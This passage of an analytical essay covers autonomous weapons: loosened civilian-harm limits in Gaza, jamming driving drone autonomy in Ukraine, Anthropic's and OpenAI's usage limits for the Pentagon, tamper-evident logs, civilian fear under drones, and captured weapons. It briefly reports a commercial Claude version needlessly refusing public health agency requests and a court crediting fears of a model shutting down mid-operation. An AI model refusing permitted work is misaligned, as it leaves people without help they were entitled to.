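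The officers also alleged that the army had raised the civilian harm it would tolerate. They said it permitted up to 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, where in the past it had permitted none, and over 100 for some senior commanders.

The Israeli army denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-check intelligence, and said officers assess proportionality separately for each strike.

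The evidence about Lavender consists mainly of anonymous officers' accounts, which the army disputes. There is better evidence about how much civilian harm the army tolerated. In December 2024 The New York Times, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier Gaza wars the limit was often zero and rarely reached ten. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had consistently followed the law. The newspaper also found that Israel tightened some of the rules from November 2023, so loosening is not always permanent.

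An autonomous weapon that hunts people would probably need similar settings, like the governor's threshold and damage limit. A government can change such settings quickly; the Israeli order came within hours of the attack. A weapon that only attacks radars is less exposed to such changes because it doesn't score people on how likely they are to be targets.

An autonomous weapon removes the chance for somebody to refuse each strike. Twenty seconds allows little checking, but an officer who recognised a name or noticed a child's age could still have stopped the strike. With an autonomous weapon, a lower threshold takes effect in every copy as soon as someone loads it.

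### How jamming widened autonomy in Ukraine

In the drone war in Ukraine, much of the pressure on the limits has come from jamming. A pilot steering a drone by radio needs the link until impact, but a jammer beside the target cuts it shortly before. In open air, a jammer with four times the power works at about twice the distance. Suppose a tank's jammer blocks the link within 800 metres. A drone that can lock on from 1,000 metres, like those with The Fourth Law's module, still gets through because the pilot marks the tank before losing the link. If the defenders quadruple the jammer's power, the link fails at about 1,600 metres, before the drone is close enough to lock on. The drone must then give up or find the tank by itself.

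Developers have moved in roughly this direction. In early 2025 Bondar described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration, and most of the software in use helped drones to navigate, recognise objects and finish an attack. Because armies also jam satellite navigation, some drones began to find their way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. By July 2026 the drones over Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. The test near Bakhmut is an exception to this order, since it came before most of these developments.

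Once a drone can navigate and complete an attack without a link to its operator, choosing the target is the main job that still needs the link. Storing a list of target types on the drone removes that need too. Each step solves a practical problem, and nobody ever has to decide that human judgement is unnecessary.

Armies can respond to jamming without making their drones fully autonomous. Optical fibre keeps a pilot in control, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. An army could also program its drones to abort whenever they lose contact. That would preserve the supervision the ICRC wants, but it would waste a great many drones near the front, where automatic guidance has reportedly raised hit rates several times over. The enemy can therefore use jamming to make a limit that depends on a radio link very hard to keep.

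### Limits set by AI companies

Suppliers can try to limit how an army uses their products. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had terms barring the US Defense Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

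Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and that the guardrails they would need do not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on reliability and that the Department had not accepted.

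The Department mainly argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Department also denied planning to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Washington Times (2026). In late February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

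Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's worry that an over-constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

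Under Secretary Emil Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. His account is disputed, but the arrangement he described resembles the two-key rule, with Anthropic holding the second key. The Department's objection is reasonable for urgent cases, because an officer facing an incoming missile could hardly wait for the company to answer a call. It is weaker for a decision to build Claude into a new weapon, which would take months.

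The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that Anthropic's limit was purely contractual. The company had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see how the Department used Claude, so it might never have found out if the Department had broken its promise.

Anthropic's competitor OpenAI says its own agreement is easier to enforce. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, that the company controls the safety software around them, and that its cleared staff stay involved. The contract also refers to the law and Pentagon policy as they stood at signing, so that loosening the policy during a war would not loosen the contract.

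The clause on weapons is less reassuring. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". But the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's directive requires human judgement about using a weapon, not manual control of it. On its own, the clause may therefore forbid very little. OpenAI relies more on keeping the model in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself. This is true of a drone with no communications link, but a connected drone could receive targets from a model in a data centre without a human selecting them. Disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means adds to the problem, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't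 Need an Overhaul*.

The Department can also turn to other vendors. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many others who had never raised such concerns. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, covering AI on classified networks. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, who opposed Google's deal from inside the company, accuses powerful people of abandoning their ethical promises under pressure.

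The military also wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records obtained by The Intercept (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). There are innocent reasons to want this. In 2025, for example, an ordinary commercial version of Claude unhelpfully refused some requests from the US public health agency. But when a model rarely refuses, its buyer has less need to override it, so there are fewer overrides to record.

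As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model in an autonomous weapon, and the dispute was about who may forbid such use in future.

### Records and inspection

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers' rules loosen too, usually without paperwork. Some of the American troops surveyed in Iraq said their unit had modified the rules of engagement, but no file would show which units did so or when. If someone changes a threshold in software, the computer can record the old and new values, the time, and who made the change.

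This advantage depends on what the computer records and who can read it. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned which objects the drone was trained to find, but only because its computer was unencrypted.

A useful record would cover the settings as well as the rules: the certainty threshold, the permitted civilian harm, the list of targets, the search area and the type of mission. Otherwise it would miss most of the changes that matter. The army would also have to make the record hard to rewrite. One standard method adds to each entry *n* a short code *h*, computed from the entry and the previous code:

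*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

*H* is a function that gives a completely different result if even one character changes. If an officer later alters entry 40, the codes from 40 onwards no longer match. An outside inspector who holds only the latest code can detect this without having seen the secret entries beforehand. The method doesn't stop an officer from leaving a change out of the log, so the weapon should also arm only if its settings match the last entry.

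Records are harder to interpret when the software learns from examples, because the log would show only that someone had replaced one large file of numbers with another. Inspectors would need to run both versions on the same recorded scenes and count the people and objects that only the new version would attack. The Pentagon already does something comparable with Claude, testing each new model against baselines before approving it for use.

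The inspectors also need to know what they are checking for. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that policies should state why humans should be involved and what kind of involvement is required (PRIO, 2025). The log entry "An officer reviewed the target" could refer to an hour's work or to a 20-second review like those described in Gaza. Inspectors could tell the two apart if the log also included the time spent and how often the officer declined to approve a target.

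American law has the beginnings of such a system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must tell Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive on autonomous weapons, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the armed forces have approved and deployed. But a commander can lower a threshold without changing the directive, and the yearly report may reach Congress months after the order takes effect. Congress could require notice within days when a change passes a set limit, such as a doubling of permitted civilian harm. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Writing these requirements into the command's procedures now would be easier than adding them during a war.

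Armies will object that an enemy would learn from the records how to avoid their weapons. This is a fair reason to delay publication and use inspectors with security clearances, but not to keep a changed setting secret from everyone outside the unit that changed it.

Even a perfect record would not restrain an army whose leaders wanted to change the limits. Israel's order of October 2023 was written down, and it came from the military's leaders. Inspectors could make a difference in such a case only if they reported to a body outside the chain of command that could suspend the weapon's use, such as a court or a parliamentary committee.

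## Fear in the communities where such weapons operate

An autonomous weapon could attack only lawful targets and still make thousands of people afraid to shop, attend funerals or send their children to school. Even if inspectors confirmed that the weapon had kept to its limits, the families living under it would probably never see the report. They would hear the engine and wonder what would make it attack. If that fear is a serious harm, bounded morality does not account for it, because its standards concern whom the weapon attacks, and people it will never attack also live in fear of it.

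### From distrust to dread

An early version of this argument appears in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research in which Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) considered robots that patrol dangerous streets or enforce a curfew in an occupied town. Following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they warned that local people might be less willing to trust an army that uses such robots. Under just war theory, armies should fight in a way that leaves lasting peace possible, and Lin and colleagues thought that winning people over would take human relationships, which machines could not provide.

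This argument is mainly about what happens after the fighting, and it takes up one paragraph of a long report. It is plausible, since people can complain to a soldier on the corner or learn his name. But Lin and colleagues offered no evidence of how a town had reacted to robot patrols.

Human rights groups later made a stronger claim about American drones. *Traumatising Skies* (2015), by Alkarama, a Swiss-based organisation that works on the Arab world, argues that the constant fear of death from a drone is itself cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. On this view, people who live with this fear are wronged even if no drone ever attacks them. Pilots flew those drones remotely, as in nearly all the cases researchers have studied, so the evidence bears on autonomous weapons only indirectly.

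### Pakistan, Yemen and Gaza

The best-known study, *Living Under Drones* (Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, 2012), examined American strikes in north-west Pakistan. It found that drones hovered over communities 24 hours a day and that people changed their lives because of them. Some stayed away from gatherings, including the tribal meetings that settle disputes, because a group might attract an operator's attention. Some parents kept their children home from school. Families were afraid to attend funerals. Neighbours and aid workers were afraid to help the injured because there was evidence that second strikes had killed rescuers.

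The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Drones causing mass trauma among civilians,’ major study finds* (2012) describes a study in which a psychiatrist said patients had "anticipatory anxiety", a constant fear of coming under attack. People also reported fainting, nightmares, insomnia, and running indoors when a drone appeared.

*Living Under Drones* took nine months and included more than 130 interviews with victims, witnesses and experts. More than 70 of the interviewees were strike survivors or immediate relatives of the dead, according to Stanford Law School's page on the study. The British charity Reprieve proposed the study, and its Pakistani partner helped find many of the interviewees, but the universities designed and wrote it independently. People who have survived a strike or lost a relative are probably more frightened than their neighbours, so the interviews cannot show how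 common this fear was, but they are good evidence that it existed and of how it affected people.

Alkarama examined whether drones also affected people who had not lost a relative to them. Between July and September 2014, its researchers questioned 100 adults and 27 children in two Yemeni villages where American drones operated. They used a questionnaire on symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, with mostly yes-or-no answers. Symptoms were similar whether or not people had lost a relative to a drone, and Alkarama concluded that living under drones was enough to cause them.

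The two groups may look alike because the fear does not depend on personal loss, or because something else was distressing everybody. More than half of Yemen's people were poor, and rebels seized key sites in the nearby capital in the last month of the survey. The interviewers also began by checking that each person knew what a drone attack was, so everyone knew what the questions were about.

Alkarama did not survey a third village that was just as poor and close to the fighting but had no drones, which would have helped separate the effect of the drones from that of poverty and war. If, to use invented figures, 60% of people in the drone villages had symptoms and 45% in the third village did, the drones would plausibly account for about 15 of the 60 percentage points. Alkarama also cites an earlier study of Yemenis by the psychologist Peter Schaapveld, but gives the share with post-traumatic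 stress disorder as 92% in one sentence and 71% in another.

The evidence from Gaza includes reports of people who fear robots. *The Sound of Fear* (Abu-Slaih, 2026) describes 19 Palestinian patients aged 15 to 39, whom Abu-Slaih treated by telephone, video and text message. All 19 had panic attacks when they heard a drone. About 80% had come to fear that their phones would explode, which Abu-Slaih connects with the exploding pagers in Lebanon in 2024. Patients had also seen or heard about ground robots packed with explosives, and had become afraid of automated systems in general.

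This is the closest any of these studies comes to fear of autonomous weapons. Abu-Slaih calls the ground robots autonomous but doesn't describe how they were controlled, though this may matter little to somebody hiding from one. A sample of 19 people already in treatment cannot show how widespread such a fear is, and all of them were living through a war that would have been terrifying even without robots.

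Better studies may not exist yet. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on drones and post-traumatic stress, finds that the evidence on targeted people and communities "remains limited". Most researchers have studied drone operators.

### Kherson

The most detailed evidence on daily life under small drones comes from Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian forces. For *They are hunting us* (2025), the UN-appointed Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people and examined over 300 videos of attacks, matching 124 of them to a location. The commission found that since July 2024 Russian operators had systematically chased and bombed civilians who were walking, cycling, waiting for buses or riding in ambulances, killing almost 150 people.

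Residents told the Commission that they waited for cloudy days to go out, or walked under trees. They also worried about ambulances, because drones attacked those too. One woman's husband bled to death in her arms while the danger delayed the ambulance crew.

Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) reached similar findings from 83 Telegram videos and interviews with 59 people, 36 of whom had survived or witnessed attacks. It documented at least 45 strikes that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately. The population of the suburb of Antonivka fell from 4,570 in May 2024 to 2,300 in December.

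That fall in population is harder evidence than a questionnaire, but it reflects ordinary prudence as well as fear. By November most of the grocery stores in the two areas studied had closed or moved, buses no longer served much of Antonivka, and people riding bicycles risked being killed. Somebody who leaves under those conditions may not have a psychological disorder.

The attacks later spread. In October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported on 226 further interviews and found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river. Local authorities counted over 200 dead and 2,000 injured. One woman said of going to bed each night, "It is a lottery". Another would not hang her washing outside because it would show the drones that somebody lived there.

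In September 2026 local officials told ABC News that Russian attacks of all kinds were killing or injuring around 20 people a day in the city, and that almost 80% of its pre-war population had left (*'The basement saved me'*, 2026). The October figures were much lower. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, gives verified totals of six civilians killed and 105 injured in the Kherson region, and suggests that a temporary local ceasefire may partly explain the drop. By 5 November the ceasefire had ended and casualties were rising again, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026).

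Russia did not answer the investigators' questions. It has accused Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones in occupied areas, but the Commission could not enter those areas to check.

Kherson shows how badly drones can frighten a city, but it is weak evidence that a weapon could obey every rule and still cause dread, because the operators there were breaking the most basic rule. Pakistan is a somewhat better but still imperfect test. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted between 2,562 and 3,325 people killed by strikes there up to September 2012, including 474 to 881 civilians. People in both places had good reason to think that a drone might kill them, by mistake or on purpose. Nobody has studied a town under a weapon that reliably attacked only lawful targets.

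### What changes when nobody is flying the drone

The constant presence of drones would continue with autonomous weapons, and could get worse. An army with 30 pilots on eight-hour shifts can keep at most ten piloted drones in the air around the clock. If the drones don't need pilots, the army is limited by how many it can buy and keep charged.

People under an autonomous weapon would also have nobody to signal to. A woman who sees a piloted drone can lift up her child and hope the operator takes pity. In Kherson, however, drone operators could see that their victims were civilians and attacked them anyway. A human operator makes a drone less frightening only if people believe the operator wants to spare them.

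Not knowing what triggers an attack is probably the most serious problem, and it also arises with weapons that people operate. Some American attacks in Pakistan were "signature strikes", in which operators targeted people they could not name because their behaviour fitted a pattern. The government kept the pattern secret, so people had to guess what looked suspicious from the air, and it was reasonable to avoid gatherings. An autonomous weapon with a secret target profile would put people living near it in the same position. They might stop carrying pipes, driving at night or repairing roofs, even though the software might ignore all three.

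People might also fear autonomous weapons less than human attackers in some ways. Lin and colleagues, like Arkin, point out that robots would not take revenge on civilians. People could also be sure that a machine was not enjoying the attacks. In Kherson, Russian channels called the human operators "hunters" and set videos of their attacks to music, and a senior hospital doctor compared the attacks to a safari.

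A machine that behaves consistently may also let people learn that it is harmless. Let *p* be the chance that the weapon attacks a person each time it passes overhead. If it has passed *n* times without attacking anybody, statisticians can usually rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of *p* above about

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Say a drone passes a farmer 20 times a day. After 15 days and 300 safe passes, he can rule out a risk above 1% per pass. That is no comfort, because at 1% he could expect an attack every five days. But if 1,000 neighbours with the same experience compare notes, they have 20,000 safe passes after a single day and 600,000 after a month. The highest risk they cannot rule out is then about one attack per person every 27 years. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

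So a town might calm down fairly quickly under a weapon that did leave civilians alone. But those 600,000 passes may not include a man carrying a drainpipe on his shoulder at dusk, and the formula doesn't cover cases that nobody has seen. The army can also load new settings overnight, after which the old observations are weak evidence of what the weapon will do. A human patrol can get new orders overnight too, but people may notice the soldiers behaving differently before anyone shoots.

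During the October ceasefire, the UN monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region, but mines continued to kill or injure people. Mines cannot be ordered to stop, as pilots can. An autonomous drone without a radio link could not be called off either, and would remain dangerous until its battery ran out. A ground weapon that could wait for months would be much worse, because people would have reason to stay frightened long after the fighting stopped.

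### Whether to publish the rules

People can relax around a weapon only if they know what it will attack, but publishing its rules also reveals them to the enemy. Stanford and NYU asked the United States to publish its criteria for signature strikes. Lin and colleagues thought armed sentry robots could guard a closed zone, provided everyone understood that the robots would treat trespassers as enemy fighters. They also wanted safeguards to keep children from wandering in by accident.

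How much a published rule would help the enemy depends on the rule, as some invented examples show.

| Published rule | What civilians could do | What the enemy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only radars that are switched on | Keep away from radars and ignore the drone elsewhere | Switch off the radars |
| Attack only tanks | Keep away from tanks | Move troops in ordinary vans |
| Never attack within 200 metres of a hospital | Shelter near the hospital | Park rocket launchers there |
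| Attack anyone carrying a long tube | Leave pipes and tools at home | Take launchers apart and carry them in sacks |

The army loses little by publishing the first rule, because air defences that turn off their radars cannot detect targets, which is much of what the attacker wanted. It loses more by publishing the second, which also shifts some danger onto civilians because other forces may start to suspect ordinary vans. Publishing the third could turn the hospital into a launch site, and patients would be in great danger if the army then dropped the rule.

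The fourth case is the worst. If the army keeps the rule secret, a plumber carrying a long tube may be killed without knowing why. If the army publishes it, fighters will stop carrying long tubes within days, and most of the people who still carry them will be plumbers.

The dilemma is therefore mild for weapons that attack a few kinds of military equipment and severe for weapons that hunt people by their appearance or behaviour. This is another point in favour of the ICRC's proposed limits on use. A treaty that confined autonomous weapons to objects such as tanks and warships would in effect publish the most reassuring part of their rules. An army could still keep the details secret, such as which radar signals are in the library. (An enemy that captures a weapon may learn some of those details anyway.)

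Publishing a targeting rule does not help residents if the rule itself threatens them. Russian channels in Kherson posted maps with a "red zone" of about 45 square kilometres and announced that their teams would destroy any transport inside it. Residents knew what would get them attacked, but many lived in the zone or had to cross it to buy food. Human Rights Watch notes that these posts were not lawful warnings, because civilians who stay in a dangerous area keep their protection.

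People also have to believe what they read. If an army that had already bombed buses announced that its new drones ignored buses, few passengers would be reassured. Outside inspectors could help, since they might keep secret how a weapon recognises a tank but still confirm that it never targets people.

### The ban on spreading terror

Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, bans acts or threats of violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among the civilian population. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers the ban part of customary law, which binds every state.

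The article applies only when spreading terror is the "primary purpose" of the violence or threat. Suppose an army sends autonomous drones over a town to destroy air-defence radars, and the noise keeps the whole town awake and afraid for a month. The article does not forbid this, because the fear is a side effect. If commanders instead keep the drones circling to threaten residents with attack, mainly so that they panic and leave, they break the rule even if no drone ever fires. The weapon, its software and the residents' fear could be the same in both cases.

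In 2006 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia upheld the conviction of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces during the siege of Sarajevo, for terrorising the city's civilians with shelling and sniping. The judges accepted that terror need not be an attacker's only purpose, and that courts can infer that purpose from the manner, timing and duration of the attacks.

The Commission made such an inference about Kherson, concluding from the circumstances of the attacks, the videos and the explicit threats that the primary purpose was to spread terror. One of the channels described its work with the words "We instil fear in the Kherson direction". Human Rights Watch was slightly more cautious and called this the apparent purpose.

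Proving purpose would be harder with autonomous weapons. In Kherson the drones sent live video to their operators, and the Commission treated this as proof that the operators knew whom they were attacking. A drone without a link has no operator watching, so investigators would have to work from the orders, the target list and the choice of area. An army that wanted to terrorise a town could claim that all of these were meant for finding military vehicles.

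Elsewhere, the law gives civilians little protection from fear caused as a side effect. Lawyers disagree about whether serious mental illness counts as an injury under the proportionality rule, and ordinary fear almost certainly does not. Alkarama therefore relies largely on human rights law. Its argument is hard to apply to a war between armies, because nearly everything in such a war frightens civilians, and a ban on frightening them would come close to banning fighting near them. A more modest rule would require commanders to reduce fear where they can easily do so, for example by flying drones higher or sending them home when there is nothing to search for.

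### What opinion surveys measure

Surveys of the general public are about a different kind of fear. In an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, 62% of respondents across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. Most respondents had presumably never heard an armed drone overhead, so their answers are evidence of moral disapproval, and perhaps of worry about the future, but not of trauma.

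Survey answers also depend on how the question is framed. Horowitz (2016), in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they considered that other countries or armed groups might develop them.

Polls in countries where drones operate are also weak evidence about the people living under them. *Living Under Drones* cites a 2012 survey in which 74% of Pakistanis considered the United States an enemy. That was a national figure, and people far from Waziristan had many other reasons to dislike American policy.

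In his 2015 article against a ban, Arkin asked people not to make decisions out of unfounded fear, and to focus on the real technical, legal and moral questions instead of pathos and hype. This is reasonable advice for diplomats in Geneva, since their fear is not evidence that a weapon is dangerous. But it does not answer the argument from dread, which is that the villagers' fear is part of the harm the diplomats should count. That fear is harmful even if the villagers are wrong about the weapon, because they would still be afraid to go to a funeral.

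## Capture by an enemy and what becomes of the rules

Armies lose drones constantly, and some come down nearly whole on the wrong side of the front. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone expert who works closely with the Ukrainian military, said that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2U drones a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). At 40 a day, if one in 50 landed intact, Ukraine would collect about 24 a month. (The one in 50 is invented.)

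In 2008 Lin and colleagues listed, among other worries about military robots, that an enemy might capture or hack them and turn them on their owners. A captor could also remove the weapon's rules before using it, copy its design, or study the rules to learn what it will and won't attack. Rules inside the weapon give some protection if he uses it unaltered, but almost none if he alters or copies it. If he studies the rules, they give him the information he wants.

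### Using the weapon as it is

Anyone with the right ammunition can use a captured rifle, but they still have to aim it. An autonomous weapon takes less skill to use because it finds and attacks its target by itself. A militia with no trained pilots could launch ten captured drones in a morning. Autonomy therefore makes this kind of capture more dangerous, at least if the captor can work out how to start the weapon and where to send it.

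The target profile may prevent a captor from using the weapon against its former owner, though. A Harpy's library holds the radar signals of its owner's enemies. If one of those enemies found an unused Harpy and launched it unaltered, it would ignore the former owner's radars and dive on the captor's. A drone that targets tanks would be more useful to a captor, especially in Ukraine, where both armies use Soviet-designed tanks. A drone that targets people would be useful to any captor, which is another reason for the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people.

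Rules inside the weapon help most when the captor cannot alter them. Suppose a gang steals a missile fitted with MinAI, the veto proposed by Galliott and Scholz. If the gang fires it at a hospital with a red cross on the roof, the missile turns away, which an ordinary missile would not do. The gang could still hit a block of flats, because the veto does not cover flats.

Limits on use survive capture much less well. A commander keeps a drone over empty desert mostly through orders and mission settings, and an enemy who captures and launches it will write new ones.

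The law of war still binds an army that captures a weapon. The 1977 protocol's duty to review new weapons applies when a state acquires or adopts one, and capture is arguably a way of acquiring it. But the captor has no manuals or test records, so a proper review would be difficult. Even a weapon that its makers understand could fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons after capture, because the captor may not know enough to predict what it will do.

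### Using it without its rules

A captor with engineers may want to keep an autonomous weapon's sensors, guidance and warhead but remove the rules that restrain it. A rifle has no such rules to remove, so it is equally dangerous before and after capture. An ordinary missile may have safety features, but without them it still needs a person to choose the target. An autonomous weapon without its rules can still find targets by itself, which makes its capture considerably worse.

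Arkin's group describes the ethical governor as largely a "bolt-on component", so the robot can operate without it. A captor who removed it would be left with something like the control software in the group's simulation, which attacked every enemy it identified.

The governor's safeguards also depend on a loyal owner. The two-person rule and the reports to military lawyers could well restrain a reckless officer who has a career to lose. A militia that captured the weapon would not care about the lawyers, and two of its members could easily agree. This is not a fair criticism of Arkin's design, because he was trying to restrain an army that wanted to obey the law, but it limits what anyone can promise about the weapon after it leaves that army.

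Engineers could instead spread the restraint through the whole control program, so that removing it would damage everything else. This might slow a captor down, but it would also make the rules harder for inspectors to read, and readable rules were one of the governor's main attractions.

Changing where engineers put the rules would not fully solve the problem. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that the abilities a robot needs to behave ethically can always serve somebody who wants it to behave badly. For example, an enemy who captures a weapon that can recognise hospitals in order to spare them could use the same ability to attack them.

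This weakens Galliott and Scholz's argument that a veto can only help civilians, because the argument holds only while whoever controls the weapon wants the veto. The added danger is probably small in their case, since a large red cross is conspicuous by design and hospitals are on ordinary maps. It would be larger for a weapon that could reliably tell civilians from fighters. A careful army could use that ability to spare civilians, but someone planning a massacre could use it to target them.

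### Copying the design

The best-known case of copying began in December 2011, when an American RQ-170 Sentinel stealth drone came down in Iran during a CIA spying mission. President Obama confirmed that the drone was American when he told reporters he had asked for it back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (2011). Iran claimed to have brought it down, while American officials said it had malfunctioned. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had spoofed the drone's satellite navigation, but The Aviationist (2026) says an ordinary fault is also possible.

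Iran unveiled a copy, the Simorgh, beside the original in May 2014. In October 2016 it released photographs of the Saeqeh, a smaller derivative that it presented as an attack drone with four precision-guided bombs. Janes describes these smaller versions as simplified and only "supposedly armed". One carried four missiles under its body, which would make it much easier to detect on radar, and had no apparent targeting system. Still, the Israeli military announced in February 2018 that it had shot down a derivative launched from Syria. In April 2026 the American military released video of an air strike on another derivative on the ground, though The Aviationist suggests the targets may have been decoys.

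The RQ-170 that Iran captured was a reconnaissance aircraft, not an autonomous weapon. The case still shows how little an owner's purpose matters after capture, because the Americans flew the drone to take pictures and within five years Iran was presenting an armed version. It also shows that an aircraft's shape is easier to copy than what made it valuable, since carrying missiles externally defeats much of the purpose of a stealth design.

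The United States later did the same to Iran. An American official told The War Zone that the military had obtained an Iranian Shahed drone and reverse-engineered it (*U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran*). That work produced LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000. The Americans based a squadron in the Middle East in December 2025 and fired LUCAS drones at Iran from the start of the war in February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper told reporters, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America" (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As "Indispensable" By U.S. Admiral*).

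The basic Shahed-136 flies to a fixed target that people enter before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The Americans therefore did not capture any software for choosing targets, and they added more advanced features themselves. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) says that LUCAS drones "are designed to operate autonomously", which could mean only that they fly without a pilot. Altman reports that the drones can coordinate in swarms while humans stay in the loop. On that evidence, LUCAS is not clearly an autonomous weapon either.

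A copied weapon can also be copied in turn. *The irony of the US repurposing Iranian drone tech to attack Iran* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the Shahed was itself said to have drawn on Israeli technology. A video that appeared in March 2026 was said to show a LUCAS recovered largely intact in Iraq, with its satellite antenna hanging from a cable. OSMP, an online database of munitions, holds a similar image from the war. If Iran or one of its allies obtained such a drone, it could study the American improvements to Iran's own design.

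In both cases the captor still needed moulds, engines and a factory. Software is much easier to copy. If a captor can read the program that recognises tanks, one intact drone could supply the program for thousands more, and the captor would not have to collect and label the training pictures. Copying is therefore a bigger problem with autonomous weapons than with rifles or ordinary missiles.

An enemy that copies the program may still have to do a lot of work on it. A Ukrainian program trained to find Russian tanks from above is of limited use to Russia, which needs to find Ukrainian tanks, and it may perform poorly with a different camera. The enemy also has no reason to copy the prohibitions. Even if it copies them, it doesn't get the officers, logs and inspectors that made the original army follow them.

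### Learning the rules

An enemy who captures an autonomous weapon may learn what it attacks, how certain an identification must be before it does, and what it will not attack. That is much more than the enemy would learn from a missile, which shows what its seeker homes in on, or from a rifle, which reveals almost nothing about when its owner would have fired. Coded ethics adds to what the enemy learns, because each prohibition describes a situation in which the enemy is safe from the weapon. The plain-language descriptions in Arkin's governor would help a captor as much as the operators they were meant for.

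The clearest cases come from Ukraine, and they are the only ones here in which the captor reportedly obtained an autonomous weapon. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code of the drone used in Zaporizhzhia was still readable in the wreckage. Ukrainian intelligence had already taken apart the V2U, which it says can search for and select targets by itself. The V2U carries a 128-gigabyte drive, which Ukrainian intelligence thinks holds pictures of the ground for navigation, and the same family of Nvidia computer as the Zaporizhzhia drone.

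A computer part is weaker evidence than readable code. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia module of the same type in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that this "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence. The missile might use the computer to choose targets, or only to navigate.

The same release lists parts of a radar-detecting seeker that Russia has begun fitting to the Geran-2, its version of the Shahed, to find and attack Ukrainian radars. If the seeker selects among the radars it detects, this cheap drone has become similar to the Harpy. If Ukrainian crews learned which signals the seeker responds to, they could judge when it was dangerous to transmit.

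An enemy who learns the rules can put his rocket launchers wherever the weapon won't fire, as with the published rule about hospitals, and the owner may not find out that the rules have leaked. Soldiers' rules of engagement leak too, since a prisoner may tell his captors when his unit is allowed to shoot. But the soldiers still in the field can notice that the enemy keeps putting launchers beside hospitals, and report it. A hundred drones with the same software and no radio link will keep behaving the same way until somebody changes the software.

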